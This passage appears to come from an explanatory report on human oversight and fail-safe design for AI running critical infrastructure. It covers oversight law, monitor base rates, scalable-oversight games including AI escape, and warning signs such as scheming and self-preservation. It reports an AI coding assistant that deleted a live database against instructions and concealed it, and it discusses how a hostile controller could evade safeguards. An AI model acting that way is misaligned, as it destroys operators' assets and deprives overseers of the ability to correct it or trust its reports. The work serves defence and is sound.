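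IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* gives his preliminary estimate for a larger model, Qwen3-32B, where he counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Nearly 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% partly reflects a different model and a different way of counting.

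Other work supports a more modest version of the claim. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers could trace a model's calculations through its neurons about as compactly as through the artificial features they usually train for the purpose. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, found that people could describe neurons concisely and predict their behaviour.

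Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron activates for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, which seem unrelated until one sees that the neuron adds the name "John" in both cases.

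Shone and Dunlap also switched off neurons to see how a model recalls facts. They usually had to switch off many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. So researchers may be able to read a fact even when the model spreads it over many neurons.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), by the same researchers, tests whether this helps with safety. Neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that other researchers had hidden in models. They generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than programs trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. An inspector who only asked such a model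 questions might wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

A list of what each neuron does would not be enough to identify an AI's plan. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that researchers can guarantee a complete picture. In his hypothetical example, a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which gives about 47 billion possible pairs, not counting larger groups. Most pairs are surely unimportant, but labelling every neuron would not show which pairs matter. Nanda also thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely.

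Even Dean Ball, who called the essay potentially one of the most important events in deep learning's history, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* that the field was very far from solving interpretability. A solution would let people watch a model's internal activity for deception while it worked. For now, researchers can read many of a model's parts and can sometimes trace how it produced one answer, but they cannot rule out a hidden plan. They also need access to the model, which an AI that controlled its own servers could refuse, so inspection is most useful before an AI gets authority over anything important.

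### What defenders need to understand

If people can't understand an AI smarter than they are, any defence that depends on predicting what it will do fails. A convincing explanation from the AI is also not a good enough reason to approve an important command. But people would not necessarily lose, because some defences depend on understanding the equipment rather than the AI. For example, people can still understand a water tower even if they can't understand the program that fills it.

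People may be able to measure the effects of a plan even if nobody understands it. For example, an AI might divert another 2% of a region's water to data centres each year. If auditors compare each year only with the one before and allow changes of up to 3%, they will never object, and after 20 years the data centres will have an extra 40% of the region's water. If the auditors instead compare each year with the starting level and allow a total increase of up to 10%, they will object in the sixth year, whatever the AI's reasons are. This works only if they chose the right quantity to measure in advance and read it from meters that the AI cannot alter.

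A superintelligence may also be able to predict people well, perhaps from their own emails and records, even if they cannot predict it. Defenders should therefore assume that the AI knows their methods. Cryptographers already do this when they design codes, so that an enemy who knows everything except the key still cannot read the message. A plan to surprise the AI would fail if the AI knew about it, but the auditors' limit would still work, because the AI would have to stay below 10% or set off an objection.

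Defence becomes harder if people also stop understanding the infrastructure. An AI that coordinates a grid's batteries and car chargers might gradually redesign the grid around its abilities. Engineers who had never fully understood the AI would then no longer know which limits kept the grid safe or which meters to read.

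## Whether human overseers would notice in time

A limit on how much water an AI may divert protects a region only if somebody reads the meter and acts before the reservoirs are empty. Human oversight means that people watch an AI's actions and can approve, veto or reverse them. Overseers have to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, decide what to do and do it before the harm is done.

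Suppose an AI stops refilling a water tower that holds six hours' supply. The operator reads the gauge every hour and needs half an hour to find the cause and another half an hour to start the pump by hand, so refilling resumes with at least four hours' supply left. If the AI instead opened a circuit breaker and set off a chain of failures across the grid within a minute, the same operator would not notice until the power had failed.

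### Four forms of oversight

Overseers can step in before an AI acts, while it acts or afterwards:

- Approval before action: this gives people the best chance of preventing harm, but they can approve only as many commands as they have time to read.
- Monitoring with a veto: one operator can cover more commands this way, but a distracted operator lets everything through.
- Later audit: people examine the records afterwards. Auditors can compare thousands of commands and find a pattern that no single command would reveal, provided that the records are accurate.
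- Independent inspection: outsiders, such as a regulator's engineers, test the system and check how the operators use it. They may notice that approval has become a formality, but they visit rarely.

A waterworks could use all four. Opening a dam gate needs approval beforehand, because an audit would come too late to recover the water. Only an audit covering several years would be likely to catch the slow diversion of water to data centres.

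### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware that they may rely on its output too readily
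- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it has done
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations that use such a system to put competent people in charge of oversight and keep its logs for at least six months. An auditor with six months of logs would learn very little about a diversion that grows by 2% a year.

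None of these duties applies to critical infrastructure yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The law firm McCann FitzGerald explains in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* that systems in use before December 2027 stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. A private power company could therefore run an older controller for years without meeting Article 14.

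The high-risk category also covers fewer systems than its name suggests. McCann FitzGerald reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, an infrastructure AI counts as high-risk only if it meets three conditions. It must be a "safety component", meaning that it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm. It must help to run road traffic, digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. And the government must have designated the organisation using it as a critical entity.

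The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* classes an AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, along with one that looks for anomalies in grid data to support decisions about shutdowns. It does not class an AI that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes as high-risk, because the link to any harm is indirect, though the Commission accepts that bad forecasts could affect the grid's stability. The oversight rules might not cover an AI that sets the targets for a waterworks' pumps if the owner described it as an optimisation tool.

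Even where Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies, it requires that people be able to oversee the system but sets no share of harmful actions they must catch. Its requirement that two people separately confirm a result covers only remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Enforcement is also uneven. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that in mid-2026 several member states had yet to appoint authorities to supervise some AI systems. One interviewee in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complained that too many people see human oversight as a panacea.

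### Why watching is hard

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Engineers automate a plant partly because they think operators are unreliable. They then leave operators the tasks that could not be automated, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where hardly anything happens. And operators who seldom run the plant by hand lose the skills they would need to take over.

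Bainbridge also saw problems with the obvious remedies. An alarm can alert the operator, but somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Managers can make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a computer has the job because it decides better or faster than people, an operator cannot check it by redoing each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

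People also tend to trust automated advice too much, which researchers call automation bias. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it in 2023 by asking 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. In the main set of 40 mammograms, 12 of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

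The radiologists had seen only a short run of correct suggestions before the wrong ones began. A grid operator whose AI has been right for a year has a better reason to trust it, and so may be even less likely to catch a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law names this bias and requires AI providers to make overseers aware of it, but gives providers and users unequal responsibility for reducing it. Awareness may not be enough. Having operators record their own judgement before they see the AI's would be a stronger measure, though they may not have time.

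An AI's speed makes it harder for overseers to notice a problem in time. An AI that takes a million actions a day takes about 350 more while an operator spends 30 seconds reading about one of them. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a 2026 report by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, warns that in a severe incident there may be too little time between detection and intervention to contain the AI.

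### A million actions and a hundred harmful ones

Suppose that 100 of the million actions an AI takes in a day are harmful, and that reviewers catch 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flag 1% of the rest. They would flag about 10,000 harmless actions along with 90 harmful ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged actions would be harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
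| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| All actions | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The reviewers raise 10,089 alarms, and 90 of them (0.9%) are real. Harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones that even a small error rate produces thousands of false alarms.

Someone then has to investigate the alarms, which at ten minutes each takes about 1,680 hours a day, or 210 people working eight-hour shifts. The first look at all million actions would take nearly another 350 people at ten seconds per action, so in practice software would have to do it.

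Because 99% of alarms are false, an investigator who handles 48 a shift sees a real one less than once every two shifts. Investigators will soon expect every alarm to be false. If they start to dismiss half of the alarms unread, the number of harmful actions they stop will fall from 90 to about 45.

A better catch rate would barely help. Even if reviewers caught all 100 harmful actions, only 1% of the alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, reviewers could wrongly flag no more than about one in 11,000 harmless actions, instead of one in 100.

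A second check is more practical. If another reviewer with the same accuracy examines only the 10,089 flagged actions, about 181 alarms remain, of which 81 (45%) are real. But 19 harmful actions now get through instead of 10. The calculation assumes that the two reviewers make independent mistakes. If both misjudge the same harmless actions, the second check removes few false alarms.

The company could also have people review only the actions that could do lasting harm. Suppose there are 2,000 of these, including 80 of the 100 harmful actions. With the same accuracy, reviewers would raise about 91 alarms, 72 of them real. A few people could investigate those properly. No one would review the other 20 harmful actions, which is acceptable only if the company has judged correctly which actions it can undo.

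Managers can keep investigators alert by planting known errors among the alarms, much as airport X-ray software adds images of weapons to scans of passengers' bags. The planted errors give investigators something to find, and managers can count how many they miss. This count is a less reliable guide to whether investigators would catch a hostile AI, which could choose harmful actions that look unlike any of the tests.

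### AI that helps people watch AI

Software that reviews a million actions would probably be an AI itself. Scalable oversight is the attempt to let a weaker overseer reliably supervise a stronger AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several methods, including debate and self-critique. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge decides between them. In self-critique, an AI points out flaws in its own work to help a person assess it.

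People could also oversee AIs in a chain, using an AI they trust to check a slightly stronger one, then using that one to check a stronger one still. The method fails if any check fails. If each of three checks independently works 80% of the time, all three work only 51% of the time.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often such chains would succeed. They had language models play four games in which one side acted as the overseer and the other tried to defeat it. They then worked out how each side's results changed with a model's general ability, rated on a scale like the one used in chess. The table gives the estimated success rate of the best chain when the AI at the top is 400 points above the first overseer. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9%.

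| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two AIs is arguing for the correct answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work with other players to find the secret opponent among them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful change hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7% looks much better than the others, but it is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. Success rates generally fell further as the gap in ability grew.

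The details are somewhat more encouraging. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, greater capability helped the attackers more than the overseers, but mainly because better attackers more often produced a change that worked, not because they hid it better. Engels and colleagues conclude that people should choose oversight tasks that favour the overseer. For example, an AI monitor at a waterworks might be good at checking whether the flow through a pipe matches the fall in a tower's level, but bad at deciding whether a long program contains a hidden flaw.

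These figures are rough. The models were playing roles assigned in a prompt, the games were simple, and the estimates for chains come from curves that the researchers fitted to single games. Models released since early 2025 may follow different curves. But the estimates don't support the hope that a chain of AI overseers would be reliable by default.

Even a low risk of losing control adds up when it is repeated. If a new generation of AI arrives every year, and each carries a 10% chance that humans permanently lose control, the chance that humans are still in control falls below half in the seventh year.

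### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A company might use many AI monitors, perhaps one for each substation. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents can behave less safely in a team than alone. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers running on the same model.

In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average to $1,445 even if the software treated nobody by mistake. The agents therefore had to choose between meeting the safety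 target and staying within the cost limit.

The researchers ran most versions about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 points or less for the two weakest.

Much of the gap was explained by diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, to discover that it missed sick patients, or to try to fix it after discovering this. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Many agents had kept to the part of the job that the manager gave them.

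Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it.

The effect varied by task. When the agents built a news recommender, Mythos Preview's gap was only 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference between teams and single agents. All five models were Anthropic's. The agents were building software rather than supervising another AI, so the evidence about monitors is indirect. Still, a monitor at each substation could report that its own equipment was fine while the region ran short of power. Monitors that run on the same model might also make the same errors.

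In experiments in the 1960s, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané found that people were slower to help in an emergency when they believed others were present. Ten overseers in a control room may therefore be less watchful than one would expect from their number, unless one of them is responsible for the whole system and has the authority to intervene.

### Warning signs at a grid or a port

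Overseers also need to know what to look for. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven signs that an AI may be moving towards a loss of control, and report that all seven have already appeared in experiments or ordinary use. The last column of the table applies them to an AI that runs a power grid or a port.

| Warning sign | What the AI does | What an operator might see |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate | Very little; perhaps missing or inconsistent reasons in its logs |
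| Manipulation | Exploits people, or works with other AIs, to get around controls | Staff reports of pressure to skip a check |
| Deception | Creates false beliefs through misstatements or omissions | A display that disagrees with a gauge or a hand count of containers |
| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | A shutdown drill or an update that fails |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Seeks access, tools or help beyond its limits | Unexpected network connections, permission requests or data transfers |
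| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues the wrong goal | Odd results in unusual conditions, such as a storm or a strike |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becomes less safe or accurate | Falling scores on a fixed test, or a change to the model that nobody logged |

Attempts to gain access are the easiest for an operator to spot, because they leave traces on networks and in permission systems that other equipment can record. A port can also catch some deception by sending someone to count the containers. Scheming is the hardest to spot, because finding it may require access to the model's reasoning or inner workings, which the developer is more likely to have than the port. The list is meant mainly for systems built on language models. A small program that balances electrical loads could drift or pursue the wrong goal, but it would not try to manipulate anyone.

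In 2025, an AI coding assistant in ordinary use deleted a company's live database against instructions and then concealed what it had done, which delayed the recovery. People discovered the deception only after the damage was done.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also define warning levels from 0, where nobody has observed any of the signs, to 5, where control has broken down and corrections no longer work. They take no position on the current level, but isolated incidents in systems already in use, such as the deleted database, fit their description of level 2. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explains that the difference between levels 3 and 4 is whether people can still reverse what is happening. By level 4 the AI may already be in use on a large scale, so overseers who wait for certainty could act too late.

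A port's managers can save time by deciding in advance how they will respond to each warning sign. They might agree that a single unexplained network connection is enough to make the AI seek approval for every action until engineers have found the cause. Most such connections would be harmless, and the port would lose some hours of fast loading each time. But the night shift could slow the AI down without having to argue for it, even if the AI had been right all year.

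## Whether systems can be built to fail safely under an untrusted controller

If overseers notice a problem too late, the equipment itself may still prevent the harm. In a fail-safe system, a fault or a loss of power or signal leaves the equipment in its least harmful state. Engineers developed the idea to handle breakdowns. An AI that works against its operators is harder to guard against, because it can look for situations the engineers did not plan for.

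### Brakes, valves and interlocks

George Westinghouse's first air brakes for trains, from 1869, used air pressure from the locomotive to press the brakes against the wheels. If a hose burst or the train came apart, the rear carriages had no brakes. In his later design, air pressure in a pipe along the train holds the brakes off, and each carriage has its own tank of compressed air. When the pressure in the pipe falls, whether because the driver let the air out or because the pipe broke, a valve in each carriage uses the air in the tank to apply the brakes.

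A fail-safe design is safe only against particular faults. In July 2013, firefighters shut down an engine on an oil train parked in Quebec. The engine had been supplying the air that kept the locomotives' brakes on, and the air slowly leaked away. The driver had set too few handbrakes to hold the train. It rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where 47 people died.

A relief valve stops a boiler from bursting. A spring holds the valve shut until the pressure reaches a level that engineers have chosen, such as 10 bar. The simplest valves need no electricity and receive no commands, so an AI that ran the boiler could raise the pressure to 10 bar but could not order the valve to stay closed.

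An interlock physically prevents a dangerous action whatever the controller commands. In a microwave oven, for example, switches cut the power when someone opens the door. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, showed the danger of leaving this job to software. Earlier models had hardware interlocks that blocked the beam when the settings were wrong, but the Therac-25 relied on software. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. In one of the earlier models, which still had the interlocks, a similar software error had only blown fuses.

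Interlocks are much better at preventing a controller from acting than at making it act. For example, a town could protect its water tower with a float switch wired directly to the pump's power supply. If the water rose too high, the switch would cut the power, and no command from the AI could restart the pump until the level fell. But the switch would do nothing if the AI let the tower run dry.

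### Keeping the safety system separate

Some dangers are too complicated for a spring or a float to detect, so refineries and chemical plants often have a safety instrumented system with its own sensors, computer and valves. Its only function is to shut the process down when temperature, pressure or some other quantity leaves the safe range. Because it is separate, a fault in the main controller should not disable it.

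Separation is harder to maintain against an attacker. In 2017 intruders tampered with the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, using malicious software called Triton. The safety system detected an error and shut the plant down, and nobody was hurt. The US government later linked the software to a Russian state research institute.

The fail-safe design worked at the Saudi plant, since the error led to a shutdown. The shutdown also led investigators to the intruders. If the attack had caused no error, the plant might have kept running with a safety system that could no longer protect it. The human attackers had to break in from outside, whereas an AI running the plant would already be on its networks. Where a spring-loaded valve can do the job, it offers better protection against a hostile controller than a second computer does, because it has no software to tamper with.

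### How a hostile controller changes the odds

Engineers often rate a safety device by the share of demands on which it fails, where a demand is an occasion when the device has to act. Suppose a shut-off valve fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and a faulty controller creates a demand about once every ten years. The valve will then fail to prevent an accident about once every 10,000 years (10 × 1,000).

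If a hostile controller creates a demand every day, the same valve will fail about once in 1,000 days, or 2.7 years. The chance of an accident in any one year rises from 0.01% to about 31%. IEC 61508, the main international standard for such devices, rates them by failures per demand only if they have to act no more than once a year, so a rating obtained on that basis would not apply under a hostile controller.

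The figure of 2.7 years assumes that the valve has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of failing each day. Many real failures instead persist, as when a valve sticks and stays stuck until someone tests it. If it sticks once in 500 years and engineers test it every year, it will stay stuck for about half a year each time, or one-thousandth of the time overall, so its chance of failing on any given demand is still 1 in 1,000. But if it worked yesterday, it will almost certainly work today, so daily demands would cause an accident only about once in 500 years. That is 20 times as often as under the faulty controller, rather than 3,650 times.

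People would probably also discover a hostile AI that kept making demands, because each one shuts the process down. If managers disconnected the controller after five unexplained shutdowns, the chance that the valve had failed by then would be only about 0.5%, even if the demands were independent.

A more capable AI could wait until the valve was out of service for repairs, or cause a kind of accident that the valve was never designed to stop. The valve's failure rate would then be of little use to the owners. They would need to know which accidents the valve is designed to stop, and whether the AI can find out when the valve is not working.

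### Systems that have to keep running

A train is usually safest when standing still. An aircraft in flight and a patient on a ventilator are not safe if the equipment stops, so designers have to make that equipment keep at least a reduced service going after a fault. Power and water systems fall between the two. A waterworks can stop its pumps for an hour without harming anyone, but not for a week.

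Fail-safe design can offer only limited protection against a hostile controller. If any unexplained fault shuts down the grid, an AI trying to cause a blackout only has to produce a fault. Engineers can make a grid split into smaller areas instead of shutting down completely, but each area still needs someone to balance its supply and demand.

Some of the aircraft involved in the nationwide grounding of US flights on 13 November 2026 were safe when stopped, and others were not. According to WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*, the disruption began when a technician installed a new router at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas, after an attempt in October had failed. He forced the installation through, unaware that the fibre-optic line was faulty, and the router flooded a backup copper line with messages.

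Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports a flood of about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Radar and radio signals became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures for more than four hours.

Planes at the gates were safe, but about 3,500 were already in the air, CBS News' *Travelers stranded and thousands of flights canceled after FAA ground stop* reports. All of them were able to land safely because the network never failed completely. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working, and that life-saving, police and military flights continued. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the grounding.

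The FAA found no sign of a cyberattack. Technicians had installed the same kind of device at least 68 times without trouble, and the companies involved still disagree about the cause. On the first day, the homeland security secretary said there was "zero evidence" of a cyberattack or a rogue AI, but investigators had not yet excluded either, according to Cyprus Mail's *Thousands of US flights canceled, delayed as air travel system recovers* (2026). A safe response therefore has to work before anyone knows whether a fault is hostile, as stopping departures did.

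### Cars that stopped in the wrong place

A response that is safe for one machine, such as stopping, can be dangerous when hundreds do it together. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge of these requests created a backlog, which left cars waiting in traffic for answers.

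The Voice of San Francisco reports that just over 800 of the cars entered the affected area and made 1,593 stops in total. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that, according to city officials, each of these stops lasted at least two minutes. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants. Even if all 70 had been on duty and had needed only 30 seconds per request, the last of 800 cars asking for help at once would have waited nearly six minutes.

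City staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, found that stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

A commentary from Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, pointed out that some of the taxis were blocking one another. Clearing such a jam requires moving the cars in the right order, which is difficult if the software and remote staff treat each car separately.

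Waymo has since changed its software so that, in a regional power cut, the company can tell the whole fleet to pass dark signals without asking a human first. This should reduce the jams, and it makes sense for cars that are slow or can't work out what to do. But it also removes one of people's chances to intervene, so it would be a mistake for a fleet whose controller might be hostile.

The new instruction also covers only one cause of a mass stop. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some ran out of power and needed towing. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should demand proof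 that robotaxi companies can handle an earthquake.

### Brakes on automated trading

Stock markets can usually pause without putting lives at risk, so they rely heavily on automatic halts, called circuit breakers. US exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, pause again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. Separate limits apply to individual shares. Exchanges introduced the first circuit breakers after the crash of 1987.

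On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers, which then ran old, defective code. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made about four million trades. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. This made matters worse, because those servers then ran the defective code too.

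The market-wide circuit breakers did not trip, because the market as a whole had hardly moved. Knight needed a limit on its own trading. It lost about $10 million a minute on average, so a cutoff after one minute might have prevented most of the loss. A US rule already required brokers to block orders that exceeded set limits, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking it. Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

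A kill function would not have reversed the trades Knight Capital had already made. It also has to be outside the control of the program it is meant to stop. An exchange can refuse a firm's orders whatever the firm's software does, so it is better to put a limit on orders at the exchange than at the firm. Similarly, a grid operator could cap how quickly any power station changes its output, using equipment at the station that the AI cannot reprogram.

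### Nuclear weapons and the always/never problem

Nuclear weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use, and must never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma. If a weapon locked itself whenever communications failed, nobody could fire it without authority, but an enemy could disarm a country by cutting its communications.

Several safeguards are meant to ensure that nuclear weapons are never used by accident or without authorization. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or able to launch one alone. For example, a launch might require two officers to turn keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule protects against one disloyal or deceived officer, but not against a false order that convinces both.

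The United States also fits nuclear weapons with coded locks, called permissive action links, which keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. The lock can limit the number of attempts. With a six-digit code and ten attempts, a person guessing at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the code, and a superintelligence would do no better unless it could learn something about the code.

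Britain has put more weight on "always". Its submarine crews do not need a code from London to fire, because an attack might have destroyed the government. Each submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do in that case.

The Soviet Union went further in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". According to former Soviet officers, leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, authority to launch passed to a small crew in a bunker. Russian commanders have said the system still exists. One argument for it was that leaders who trusted it would feel less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning.

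Most fail-safe systems stop the equipment when the signal is lost, but Perimeter makes a launch more likely. This is especially dangerous if an untrusted AI runs the communications. The crew in the bunker would be the last safeguard, and they would know only what their instruments showed them.

Several governments have promised to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. The United States promised in 2022 to keep a person "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them, and Britain and France made similar commitments. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia had not made a comparable promise by then.

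None of these promises includes inspections. They are also easier to keep for the launch order than for the analysis behind it. A president with ten minutes to respond to a warning, whose staff rely on AI to judge whether it is real, would formally make the decision but might have little basis for rejecting the AI's assessment.

### Limiting an AI's permissions in advance

Designers can also limit what an AI is able to do before they put it to work. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommends this partly because researchers disagree about which abilities would let an AI escape human control, and how strong those abilities would have to be. Owners can decide what to connect an AI to without settling that question. Much like the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the playbook focuses on an AI's setting,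 its permissions and its "affordances", which are its means of affecting the world, such as internet access or the ability to run code. An AI with access to a social media site might have permission to read it but not to post. The playbook adds that the AI's task also matters, because an AI that scans old military documents is much less dangerous than one that helps choose targets.

Before giving the AI a permission, the owners would ask whether the task requires it and what else the AI could do with it. They would then grant only the permissions the task needs, a rule security engineers call least privilege. An AI that plans when to fill a water tower needs level readings and a demand forecast, but not an email account, the power to create new users or any connection to the float switch.

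Stix and colleagues ask owners to consider every action that an affordance could enable. Owners can do this for a pump with three speeds, but not for an AI that can write and run its own programs. For such an AI, a short list of approved actions is more realistic.

CISA and ASD's ACSC give more specific advice for industrial plants. Besides limiting active AI control without a person in the loop, owners should:

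- send data out of the plant to the AI, so that it has no permanent connection back in
- set limits for safe operation, and return to ordinary automation or manual control when the AI's performance falls below a set standard
- check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or an operator's own senses
- prepare ways to bypass or replace the AI, and insist that vendors let operators switch off AI features in the equipment they sell.

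The agencies also warn that AI may be too slow for some control loops and may not meet the safety standards normally required of such equipment. All their advice is voluntary.

Some of these measures work better against faults than against hostility. Returning to ordinary automation when the AI performs badly will protect a plant from a model that has drifted, but a hostile AI could perform well until it no longer needed to. Sending data out without a connection back in is stronger, because it removes the AI's access whether the AI is faulty or hostile. A person then has to transfer each recommendation to the controls, which is practical for a daily pumping schedule but not for balancing a grid every second.

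Stix and colleagues admit two weaknesses in their approach. Restrictions make an AI less useful, so owners will face pressure to relax them. A more advanced AI might also persuade people to grant it more permissions, or get around the restrictions in a way nobody has foreseen. Hardware can help with the pressure to relax restrictions. An administrator can change a software permission in seconds, perhaps at the AI's own suggestion, but somebody has to visit the water tower with tools to remove a float switch, which gives others a chance to object.

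### When safety devices cause accidents

Adding safeguards does not always make a system safer, because each safety device is another part that can fail and interact with the rest. Perrow's "normal accidents", which Jackson expects from AI too, happen no matter how good the safety devices are.

In 1966 some of the fuel in the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit melted after a piece of metal plating came loose and blocked the flow of coolant. Designers had added the plating to the bottom of the reactor vessel as an extra safety measure. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, an electrically operated relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators believed it had closed.

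A circuit breaker can also change how people behave. In January 2016 China introduced one that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. It tripped twice in its first four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading. Regulators concluded that investors were hurrying to sell before it could trip, and suspended it.

AI may make interactions between failures more common. CISA and ASD's ACSC accept that connecting an AI to industrial equipment inevitably creates new ways for the whole system to fail, and that it can link actions more tightly, so that one failure leads to another. If the owners add a second AI to watch the first, they have two systems they do not fully understand.

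Perrow's objection is weaker against some safeguards than others. A float switch adds one simple part that an engineer can test in a minute. Engineers can also make a system safer by loosening the connections within it. If a town doubles the size of its water tower, a six-hour reserve becomes twelve hours, and the staff have longer to find a problem, whatever caused it. Removing a permission that an AI doesn't need makes the system simpler.

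Perrow thought societies should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, because the accidents they could cause were too terrible and no design could rule them out. Stix and colleagues propose a narrower ban. They would allow AI into some high-stakes settings under strict limits, but would refuse it direct control of nuclear weapons whatever the benefits and safeguards.

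## Whether backups and manual operation would work

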